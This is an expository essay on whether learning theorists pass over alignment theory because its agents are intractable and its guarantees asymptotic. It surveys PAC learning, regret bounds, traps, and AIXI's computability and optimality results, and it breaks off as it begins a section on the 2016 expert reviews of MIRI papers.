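# Intractable and Asymptotic Results in AI Alignment Theory, and Why Learning Theorists Rarely Take Them Up

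## What learning theorists ask of a theorem

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Much of the work on it is experimental, but a small part is mathematical. In this part, a researcher defines an idealized learning agent, makes assumptions about the world it acts in, and proves that the agent will behave well there. Many of these agents assign a probability to every world in an enormous class and revise all the probabilities after each observation, which no computer could do. The theorems also often describe only how the agent behaves in the limit of infinite time, without estimating how long it would take to get close to that behavior.

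Learning theory is older and much larger than alignment theory, and its researchers also work by proof. They study what a machine can learn from data and how much data and computation that takes. Most of them have not worked on this branch of alignment theory. The usual explanation is that they want efficient algorithms and explicit rates, so they have little interest in theorems about how agents that can't be run would behave in the limit of infinite time. Their history is a good place to start testing this explanation, because they once worked to an asymptotic standard and gave it up.

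### From learning in the limit to probably approximately correct learning

The asymptotic standard came from E. Mark Gold, who in the 1960s studied how a learner could identify an unknown language from examples. A language here is a set of strings or numbers. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, introduces the idea to Berkeley students with a guessing game. A teacher thinks of a set of whole numbers and reveals its members one at a time, never confirming a guess. After seeing 6, the learner guesses the set {6}. After 18, it guesses the multiples of 6, and 60 fits that guess. But 14 does not, so the learner switches to the even numbers, and 1002 fits that guess too.

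Gold counted a class of languages as learnable if there is a single algorithm whose guesses, for every language in the class, eventually settle on the right answer and never change again. In his 1967 abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, he required only that this happen after "some finite time". This is a weak guarantee, because that time could be a billion years, can differ from one language to the next, and can pass without the learner ever knowing. Gold required the learner to be computable, but he set no limit on how long it takes over each guess or how many examples it needs.

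Even so, many classes fail the test. Gold compared two ways of presenting a language: a "text", which lists only strings that belong to it, and an "informant", which also labels strings that do not. With an informant, a learner can identify any language in the large class called context-sensitive. From text alone, it cannot identify even every regular language, the kind that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize, because it can over-generalize. Suppose the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Shafer shows that if the learner succeeds on the infinite language, there must be some finite run of examples after which no further string from that language will change its guess. But those examples also form a finite language. If that is the true language, the teacher can repeat its strings forever and the learner will keep guessing the infinite one. Extra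 computing power does not help, since the argument does not depend on how much the learner has.

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) introduced a different criterion for learning. He wanted machines that provably learn whole classes of concepts in a feasible, meaning polynomial, number of steps, with classes rich enough for general-purpose knowledge. A concept is a yes-or-no rule, which for Valiant was a Boolean formula. The learner receives random examples from a fixed distribution it does not know. Whatever that distribution is, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produce a rule whose error on it is at most 1/h. The learner's running time may grow only polynomially in h, the number of variables and the size of the program it is trying to learn. Later writers replaced h with two parameters, an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the criterion became known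 as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" allows for a small remaining error.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a simple, concrete example of such a guarantee. A learner has to work out what "medium build" means for men, where the true rule is a range of heights combined with a range of weights, which forms a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner looks at randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium build or not, and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all the positive cases. Its error can exceed ε only if the sample missed at least one of four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each holding at least ε/4 of the population. The chance that m examples all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so the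 chance of missing any of the four is at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is at most δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For 10% error and 95% confidence, 176 men are enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights, and the learner only has to find the minimum and maximum height and weight among the positive cases.

Shafer gives two reasons why Valiant's criterion displaced Gold's. The first is that Gold's model contains no probability, so his learner cannot treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Someone who has watched a colleague order pasta or soup a million times, and never salad, will doubt that salad comes next, but Gold's learner can infer no more from those million lunches than from one order of each. The second is that Gold did not account for time, memory or data. Researchers who stayed with his model found this hard to fix. *Complexity Issues in Identification*, a textbook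 chapter from that tradition, reports no standard notion of "feasible" identification and no agreement on how to measure the computation it requires. The award commentary in MacTutor's *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award* adds that the field had no agreed foundations before 1984, so researchers who failed to solve a learning problem could not tell whether the problem was impossible or the failure was their own. Valiant's definition let people ask how much data and computation a problem needs, and prove that some problems need too much.

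This fits the usual explanation fairly well, but within five years of Valiant's paper, theorists were proving some of the field's best-known results without requiring efficient computation. Blumer and colleagues began with a notion of learnability that, in their words, "imposes no restrictions of feasibility or even computability". They proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the concepts in the class can label in every possible way; for rectangles on a chart it is 4. This result is information-theoretic, meaning that it concerns how much data a learner needs when computing power is unlimited. They also gave an explicit formula for the sample size, which is looser than the argument made for rectangles and gives roughly 2,250 men for the "medium build" problem.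 They turned to efficient algorithms only afterwards, and for those they needed the further condition that a polynomial-time method can find a rule consistent with the data.

### Regret, and two questions about any guarantee

In Valiant's model, the learner is evaluated only after training. For an agent that has to act while it learns, theorists usually measure regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than a reference policy over a stated period. The reference may be the best policy in some class or the policy of a mentor, a trusted person the agent can consult. If regret over T steps grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks toward zero, and theorists call the learner "no-regret".

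A finite-time bound gives an explicit limit on a learner's regret after a given number of steps. For example, if total regret after T steps is at most 10√T, then average regret per step is at most 0.01 after a million steps. An asymptotic guarantee only describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, so a learner can satisfy it and still do nothing useful for its first trillion steps.

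Learning theorists also ask whether the algorithm can be computed, and how efficiently. An efficient algorithm has a running time that grows at most polynomially in the size of the problem. A merely computable one eventually finishes, but may take far too long to be useful. No program can carry out an uncomputable one. The answers on time and on computation are largely independent, and the word "impractical" does not distinguish between them.

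In prediction with expert advice, a learner picks one of N experts to follow in each of T rounds, then sees every expert's loss for that round, a number between 0 and 1. Under exponential weighting, each expert starts with a weight of 1. After every round the learner multiplies each weight by e^(−η × that expert's loss), where η is a fixed learning rate, and it picks experts at random in proportion to their weights. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the standard theorem, from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, that the regret (the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single expert) is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

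The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts, which starts at N. In each round, the logarithm of this weight falls by at least η × (learner's expected loss) − η²/8. After T rounds, the logarithm is at most ln N − η × (learner's total loss) + η²T/8. It is also at least the logarithm of the best expert's weight, which is −η × (best expert's total loss). Comparing the two expressions and dividing by η gives the theorem. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the bound, which becomes √(T ln N / 2).

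With N = 2^1000 experts and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the natural logarithm of N is only about 693, so the regret is at most about 18,600, or 0.019 per round. The learner does nearly as well as the best expert, with no assumption about where the losses come from. Doubling the number of experts would barely change the bound. The learner therefore needs little data, but the computation is infeasible because the algorithm has to store and update 2^1000 weights, a number with 302 digits.

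Replacing the weights with a cleverer algorithm would not make the problem tractable when the experts are an arbitrary collection. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) gave the learner an oracle that finds in a single step the best expert for any mixture of past rounds. They found an algorithm whose total running time grows as √N, and they proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Here √N is 2^500, so the running time is still infeasible even with the oracle. The problem can be much easier when the experts have structure. For instance, the experts might be all the routes through a road network, with losses that add up along the roads. Hazan and Koren note that in many such settings, known algorithms run in time polynomial in log N. An intractable theorem about a huge, unstructured class may therefore have an efficient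 counterpart for a more structured one, though someone has to find it.

Learning theorists still treat how much data a problem needs and how much computing it needs as separate questions. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, studied a learner that chooses points in a d-dimensional space and is compared with a reference policy that switches k times among a handful of fixed points. For one family of curved loss functions, a learner with unlimited computing power can keep its regret to about d + k, while the best known efficient algorithm has regret of about d × k. Assos and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can get much below k√d, assuming a conjecture about how hard it is to detect a planted cluster in random data. With d and k both at 1,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 2,000 for the unlimited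 learner and 1,000,000 for the efficient algorithm, and the lower bound for efficient algorithms is about 32,000. Nobody would run the algorithm that achieves 2,000, but the paper uses it as the standard for measuring how much regret the need for efficiency adds. That use is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning theorists have no use for intractable results.

### Realizability and Bayes-optimality

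Gold and Valiant both assumed realizability, which means that the thing to learn belongs to the class under consideration. For an agent, this means that the true environment is among its hypotheses. The bound for expert advice does not require this assumption, because it compares the learner only with the best expert available, however bad that expert is.

Exponential weighting is related to Bayesian reasoning. Suppose each expert is a forecaster who assigns probabilities to what will happen next, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what did happen. With η = 1, the weight update is then exactly Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of w, and who forecasts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses, will lose in expectation at most ln(1/w) more than the true hypothesis, summed over all time. With equal prior probabilities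 on 2^1000 hypotheses, this bound is again about 693. If w is zero, there is no guarantee. This largely explains why the ideal agents of alignment theory need so much computation. To make realizability plausible for the real world, a theorist has to include an immense class of hypotheses, and the agent must keep a probability for every one of them.

A Bayes-optimal agent uses those probabilities to choose the policy π that maximizes Σ w(ν)V(π, ν), where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν, w(ν) is the current probability of ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward from following π if ν is true. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, takes every computable environment as a hypothesis. Planning requires more computation on top of updating the probabilities, because the agent has to evaluate its possible futures under each hypothesis.

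By definition, a Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward averaged over the agent's own prior, but this does not guarantee good results in the agent's actual environment. The agent may do badly there forever, even if realizability holds and its computing power is unlimited.

### Traps

A trap is a state from which the learner can never recover the reward it has lost. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell", which has two environments, A and B. In A, choosing action 1 at the first step leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while action 2 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In B, the effects are swapped. The learner cannot tell A from B before its first choice.

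Let p be the probability that the agent starts with action 1. This probability is the same in both environments because the agent has no information yet. Over T steps the expected regret is (1 − p)T in A and pT in B, and the larger of those is at least T/2. So every learner has an average regret of at least one half in at least one of the two environments, however large T is. This holds even though there are only two hypotheses, one of them is true, and the Bayesian calculation is simple. The agent knows which environment it is in after a single step, but by then it can't use that knowledge to reduce its regret.

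A Bayes-optimal agent does no better. If it starts out 51% confident in A, it takes action 1, which is the right choice given its prior, but it loses everything if it is in B.

If the agent could choose again at every step, the same example would be trivial. It could try each action once, lose one unit of reward, and stick with the better one. Past mistakes also do no lasting harm in prediction with expert advice, because the learner faces the same losses as the expert it competes with, whatever it picked before. In environments between these extremes, recovery is possible but slow. The standard measure of how slow is the diameter D, the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reports that some regret of order √(DSAT) is unavoidable in the worst case,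 where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. If recovery takes four times as long, the unavoidable regret doubles. In an environment with a trap, the diameter is infinite because the agent can't get back out, so an upper bound that grows with D guarantees nothing.

A theorist who wants a regret bound therefore has to assume that the problem doesn't arise or add something to the setup. Plaut and colleagues classify the options. The most common is to assume that the agent can recover from every error, for example because someone resets it periodically or because every state is reachable from every other. Another is to tell the agent in advance which actions are safe, and a rarer one is to let it ask a mentor. Some theorists instead compare the agent with a reference policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in Hell succeeds by that measure, because no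 other policy could do better from there.

Plaut and colleagues write that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that errors are recoverable. They have some reason to stress this gap because they are promoting an alternative, but the role of the diameter in the standard bounds supports their claim. Their observation also suggests a rival to the usual explanation for why learning theorists pass over alignment results. Irreversible mistakes are a central worry in alignment, but the standard assumptions exclude them. Learning theorists may be passing over the results because they address a problem outside the field's usual questions, which faster algorithms or sharper rates would not change.

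### How to test the usual explanation

Learning theorists may stay away from certain theorems in alignment theory because the agents are intractable and the guarantees asymptotic. If so, experts who read such work closely should raise those two objections ahead of complaints about relevance or unnatural assumptions. Learning theorists should also begin to take an interest when someone turns an idealized result into a finite-time bound or an efficient algorithm. This second kind of evidence would be more telling, because the question stays the same while the computation required or the rate of convergence changes.

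It would also count against the claim if learning theorists took up asymptotic or intractable work of their own accord, as they recently have with a version of Gold's model for language generation. So would alignment research that has explicit rates and appears at learning theory conferences but still attracts little follow-up. Acceptance at a conference is weaker evidence of interest than follow-up work, because it shows only that a few reviewers thought a paper correct and worth presenting. A lack of follow-up is weak evidence too, because most theory papers get little, whatever their subject.

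Intractability seems the weaker explanation for why learning theorists rarely take up these results, because they readily assume unlimited computing power when they study how much data a problem needs. The case for asymptotics is better, since Gold's criterion was replaced by one with explicit bounds, though partly because Gold's had no notion of probability.

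## AIXI and its optimality theorems

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to describe how an agent could act in a completely unknown world with unlimited computing power. Much alignment theory starts from it. AIXI combines a method of prediction with a method of planning, and no computer can run either. The predictor has a finite bound on its total error, but the agent has no comparable guarantee.

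### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff devised the predictor in the 1960s. It reads a sequence of bits and, before each one, gives a probability that the bit will be 1. A computable probability distribution μ, called the source, generates the sequence. The source could be a fair coin, the binary digits of π, or any other process a program can describe.

The predictor starts by giving every possible source ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. That length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. A source with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. After each bit, the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule.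 Suppose the 20-bit source predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, while the 10-bit source treats each bit as a coin flip. Their weights are equal after ten bits, and the 20-bit source has the larger weight after eleven.

Solomonoff's bound limits the predictor's total error over an infinite sequence:

Σ E(Mₜ − μₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Here Mₜ is the predictor's probability that bit t is 1, μₜ is the true probability, E is the average over the sequences that the source might generate, and the sum runs over all t. The proof starts from the ln(1/w) limit on a Bayesian's extra logarithmic loss, which equals K(μ) ln 2 when the true source has prior weight w = 2^(−K(μ)). By Pinsker's inequality, the squared gap between two probabilities for a bit is at most half the expected extra loss from using the wrong one, which gives the factor of one half.

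For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347. Each step where the predictor's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives similar bounds for the number of wrong guesses. If a 1,000-bit program generates a deterministic sequence, the predictor makes at most about 1,400 mistakes in total. If the source is random, even someone who knew it would sometimes guess wrong. If that person made a million mistakes, the predictor would make at most about 76,000 more on average.

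Computing this predictor's probabilities exactly would require determining which programs eventually produce more output and which run forever without producing any more, and no algorithm can do that in general. The predictor is therefore uncomputable, which is the strongest form of intractability, although its guarantee is finite.

The bound has weaknesses. It limits the total error but not its timing, and no computable function gives a time after which the probability the predictor assigns to wrong next symbols in a predictable sequence will stay below a chosen level. The bound also depends on the universal machine. Switching machines changes K(μ) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two programming languages, but Leike points out that this constant can be large enough to prevent any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine. On a machine whose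 shortest program is a million bits long, the bound allows over a million mistakes on even the simplest sequence.

Later researchers gave up some of the predictor's generality for speed. Leike's thesis, for example, discusses the speed prior, a computable alternative that penalizes slow programs as well as long ones. It suits sources whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate. If someone who knew such a source's probabilities would make only finitely many mistakes, the number of extra mistakes made using the speed prior grows at most with the logarithm of the sequence's length. *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* goes further, with predictors that are efficient in both time and memory. It comes from the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's program to build a mathematical theory of agents for use in alignment. Its mistake bounds use narrower measures of simplicity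 than Kolmogorov complexity. One is the size of the smallest straight-line program for the sequence, a list of instructions that each join two earlier strings. About twenty such instructions can write "01" a million times.

Complexity theorists are studying the open question of whether an efficient algorithm could learn to predict every efficiently generated sequence, as Solomonoff's predictor does for every computable one. Mainstream theorists have therefore taken up at least one problem that comes from an uncomputable ideal.

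### From prediction to action

AIXI extends the predictor to a world that responds. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An environment ν is now a rule that gives the probability of any series of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI combines all the environments into a single mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

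The sum runs over every environment ν whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, a class that includes every computable environment. As before, environments with shorter programs get more weight.

AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under this mixture. For an agent that lives for m steps, the rule is:

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

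The γ terms are discount factors, which set how much the agent values a reward at each step. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For every complete future up to step m, the agent multiplies the discounted total reward by the probability of the percepts. It then works backward, averaging over possible percepts and choosing the best action at each step, until it reaches the action it has to take now. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, rather than the maximum value. The Bayesian updating happens inside ξ, where an environment that gave the agent's past percepts a low probability contributes little to the sum.

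Even if the agent knew the values of ξ, brute-force planning would be infeasible. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and 50 steps left, there are 4^50 futures, or about 10^30.

Part of Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction still holds when an agent must also act. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the rewards that its own behavior brings, but does not generally learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. This is because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

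### How far AIXI is from computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how uncomputable AIXI is, using limit computability as the measure. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of answers that converges to the right one. The program never indicates when it has reached the right answer, so someone who stops it early gets an answer of unknown quality. For example, no program can decide in general whether another program will ever halt, but this question is limit computable because a program can answer "no" while it runs the other program and change its answer to "yes" if that program halts. The idea is close to Gold's criterion for learning a language.

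Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ideal that no ordinary program can approach is useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI is not limit computable, for two unrelated reasons. The first is that choosing an action requires AIXI to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. A program can estimate the two values more and more closely, but if they are equal, its answer about which is larger may keep changing forever. This problem goes away if the agent can settle for any action whose value is within some small ε of the best.

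The other obstacle comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite lifetime. Some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts after a while, which one can interpret as the world ending or the agent dying. The original definition ignores all rewards in such histories. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter switched to a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, and proved that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is then limit computable.

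Limit computability is progress, but it gives no rate of convergence. The program that approximates AIXI's next action could run for a billion years without getting close, and nobody could tell from its output whether it was close. So the computation has only an asymptotic guarantee, and this is separate from how long the agent takes to learn about its environment.

Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, a computable environment could simulate AIXI, give reward 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and give reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own behavior. It would still give this environment a fixed positive weight, so it would expect more reward from deviating. This is a contradiction, because AIXI always takes the action with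 the highest expected reward.

Hutter had already proposed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that could run in principle. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for short programs that provably never overestimate their own value. At every step it runs each of these programs for a limited time and follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike found a universal machine on which no program can pass this test, however high the limits are set. The machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic as it runs and would output an impossible value if it found one. Proving that a program never overestimates its value would therefore require proving that arithmetic is consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed cannot be done within arithmetic.

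Joel Veness and colleagues built a more practical approximation of AIXI in 2011. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a restricted family of models that predict from recent history, and it samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. It can learn simple games, but the guarantees for the full class of environments do not apply to it.

### Pareto optimality and the choice of machine

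AIXI's uncomputability would matter less if AIXI were provably the best possible agent. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality in that class does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

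The proof starts by assuming that some rival policy beats a given one, such as always doing nothing. At some point in some history, the two must choose different actions. The class is large enough to include a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing and 0 forever to one that acts. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not beat doing nothing. The same argument works for any other policy, because the class also includes an environment that rewards that policy's behavior.

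AIXI also has the highest possible expected reward averaged over all environments, when the average uses AIXI's own weights. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this weighted average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent on their scale. But the weights come from program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, changing the machine changes the error bound only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

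"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" uses a "dogmatic prior" as its main example. Such a prior can be built for any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. It includes an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture ξ as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once the agent presses right. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It is a legitimate prior for AIXI because every environment still has some positive weight. While the agent presses left, the two parts make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays about 99% confident that pressing right would end all reward, and it keeps pressing left as long as it expects this to yield more than 1% of the maximum reward.

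Such priors are hard to rule out as contrived. One could require that programs for an ordinary machine need only a short translator to run on the new one, but by Leike and Hutter's calculation, the machine behind this dogmatic prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run any such program. Requiring a short translator in the other direction as well would exclude more cases, but the result would depend on which machine counts as ordinary. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural machine by how easily machines can simulate each other, and found that his method does not pick out any machine.

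An agent with a dogmatic prior could be rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly and still get only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half. An AIXI built on one universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence when measured with the weights of another. With some machines' weights, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that their results undermine "all existing optimality properties for AIXI". The problem is that the agent never collects the evidence that would correct its prior, not that it lacks computing power or converges slowly.

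### Optimality in the limit

A natural remedy for AIXI's heavy dependence on its prior is to require that an agent eventually do well in every environment, whatever prior the agent starts with. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) formalizes this requirement by comparing, at each step, the expected future reward of the agent's policy with the most any policy could earn from that point on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

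Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayes-optimal agent is, in the class of all computable environments. At some point such an agent stops exploring because it expects more reward from its current strategy. The environment could then change without the agent ever detecting it.

No deterministic agent can meet the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment with two actions, where "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. To be strongly optimal here, the agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But another computable environment looks the same until the agent has made a long run of "down" choices, after which "down" pays 1 forever. An agent that no longer makes such runs can't tell the two environments apart, so in the second it keeps earning 1/2 when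 it could have had at least 3/4, even after counting the reward lost during the run.

Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that meets the weak standard in deterministic computable environments if it discounts future rewards at a constant rate. The agent resembles AIXI but adds bursts of exploration that are long enough to discover delayed rewards and rare enough not to reduce the average. It is uncomputable. Any agent without randomness that meets the standard must be, because an environment could simulate a computable one and reward the opposite of whatever it does. For some ways of discounting, even an uncomputable agent without randomness can't meet the standard. For example, if the agent at step t cares about roughly the next t steps, each thorough exploration takes up a constant fraction of its life, which is too much to leave the average unaffected.

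In his doctoral thesis, Tor Lattimore extended the result to environments with randomness, using an agent called BayesExp. Leike studied Thompson sampling, a simpler method that long predates AIXI. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment in any countable class, for any discount function. Any environment the agent has not ruled out always has some chance of being drawn, so the agent, unlike AIXI, doesn't stop exploring.

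These guarantees are weaker than they look, because they compare the agent's policy with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. In a trap the gap is zero, since no policy can do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter say that an agent could lead itself into an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal. Exploration makes this likely. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, since otherwise it can't rule out that they lead to something better. This is a serious defect for anyone worried about irreversible mistakes, and later work on the same framework used pessimism to avoid it.

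Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with a policy that acted well from the start. Leike proved that the average regret per step of Thompson sampling goes to zero if the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent can behave as badly as possible up to step t, switch to the best policy, and still expect nearly as much future reward as one that behaved well all along. The difference goes to zero as t grows. This is a strong assumption if the agent discounts at a constant rate, because the agent then looks only a fixed distance ahead and recovery has to become faster over time. The assumption is more reasonable if the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

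The theorem gives no convergence rate. Leike writes that he has "no ambition to provide concrete convergence rates", and that the polynomial bounds learning theorists usually demand are impossible in environments this general.

### The password game

*The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) gives a simple example of why an agent's regret cannot be bounded by something like K × D × √T, which would be ideal. Here K is the length of the environment's description in bits, which measures how much the agent has to learn. D is the diameter, which measures how long the agent takes to recover from mistakes, and T is the number of steps.

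Suppose the agent sits at a terminal and types a 30-bit password, one bit per step. If the password is wrong, the terminal clears and the agent starts again. If it is right, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it stays logged in. There are no traps, since the agent can always try again. The diameter is only about 30, because someone who knew the password could type it in 30 steps. The password adds only about 30 bits to the description of the environment.

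But there are 2^30 possible passwords, a little over a billion, and each wrong guess eliminates only one. On average the agent needs about 537 million guesses, or 16 billion steps. In its first billion steps it can make 33 million guesses, which gives it a 3% chance of finding the password. Its expected regret over that period is about 984 million. Even with a generous 300 bits for the rules of the game, K × D × √T is only about 313 million, so the hoped-for bound is false. Changing the exponents doesn't fix the bound, because each additional 10 bits in the password multiply the number of guesses by 1,024, while a polynomial in K and D barely changes.

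Unlimited computing power doesn't help the agent, because it has no information to compute with until it guesses correctly. In a prediction problem, the learner would eventually see the password, and a Bayesian learner's total loss would be proportional to the password's 30 bits. The predictor's loss grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, whereas the agent's loss can grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

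Lattimore, Hutter and Peter Sunehag found a finite bound of this form in 2013. They assumed that the true environment is one of N known environments, which can be arbitrarily complex. For a fixed accuracy, confidence and discount rate, their algorithm is close to optimal in all but roughly N log² N steps, with high probability. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. Like asymptotic optimality, the bound doesn't protect against traps. It shows that an explicit guarantee is possible for general environments when the class is finite, but it doesn't extend to AIXI's class, which is infinite.

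The usual bounds in reinforcement learning don't give a useful guarantee for the password game either. They grow with the number of states, and the game has about a billion, one for each string the agent might have typed so far. Over a billion steps, a bound proportional to √(DSAT) exceeds the largest possible regret. The standard theory gets useful rates by studying environments with few states or special structure, and Kosoy notes that efficient algorithms exist for several such classes. Work on AIXI lacks such rates mostly because its class of environments is so large, and a cleverer proof would not supply them.

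### Reception and replies

Reviewers at learning-theory conferences were evidently willing to accept theorems that concerned uncomputable agents and gave no rates. Hutter's paper on Pareto optimality appeared in 2002 at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), the field's leading conference, which also accepted Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors in 2015. Orseau's negative result and Lattimore and Hutter's paper appeared at Algorithmic Learning Theory, a smaller conference in the same field, in 2010 and 2011. Leike and Hutter's computability results appeared at a conference on uncertainty in AI, and the finite bound of 2013 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. But a large share of these papers came from Hutter and his students at the Australian National University, so the acceptances are better evidence of tolerance than of wide interest.

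Many alignment researchers have their own objections to AIXI. Kosoy regards it as a useful toy model but lists several shortcomings. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, while a real AI system would run on a computer that its own actions could damage. It also fails when the world contains other agents like it. AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so they leave out any world that contains a second AIXI. Leike's thesis offers a partial solution, a larger class of environments in which agents can reason about each other and learn to play nearly optimal responses. Kosoy objects that this works only if all the agents rely on the same idealized source of answers about one another's behavior, as if someone had designed them together.

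AIXI's defenders have recently replied that many of these objections are correct but too vague to be useful. They argue that no other mathematical model of general intelligence handles an agent's place in the world much better, and that a small modification of AIXI might be enough. They want critics to prove exactly where the model fails, as complexity theorists do when they turn obstacles into theorems. That request is reasonable, though the existence of a suitable modification is also a conjecture.

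AIXI's defenders also have an answer to the results on bad priors. They argue that the choice of a universal machine encodes some knowledge about the world, and that nobody should expect an agent with badly wrong beliefs to act well. An agent convinced that pressing a button would be disastrous is right not to press it. This is a fair defense of Bayesian reasoning, but the designer must still find a good prior, with no theorem to help. More practically, the defenders suggest correcting the agent's beliefs by giving it a record of what happens when someone else presses the button. AIXI would learn from this record, since its predictions improve as it sees more of any history. But its good behavior would then depend on a person who knows which buttons are safe to press.

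## The 2016 expert reviews of two MIRI papers

In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned expert reviews of two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment. The reviews were meant to help Open Philanthropy decide how much money to give MIRI. The papers' results are about as idealized as those on AIXI, and the reviews are public.

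MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five recent results it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers, and used four of its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It asked the outside reviewers whether each result was new, sound and significant, and how long a capable researcher would need to produce something similar. The advisers also judged whether the work would help make AI safe.

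Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of each of the two papers, two by outside reviewers and one by an adviser. Six reviews are a small sample, but unlike most learning theorists, these reviewers had a reason to read the papers closely.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

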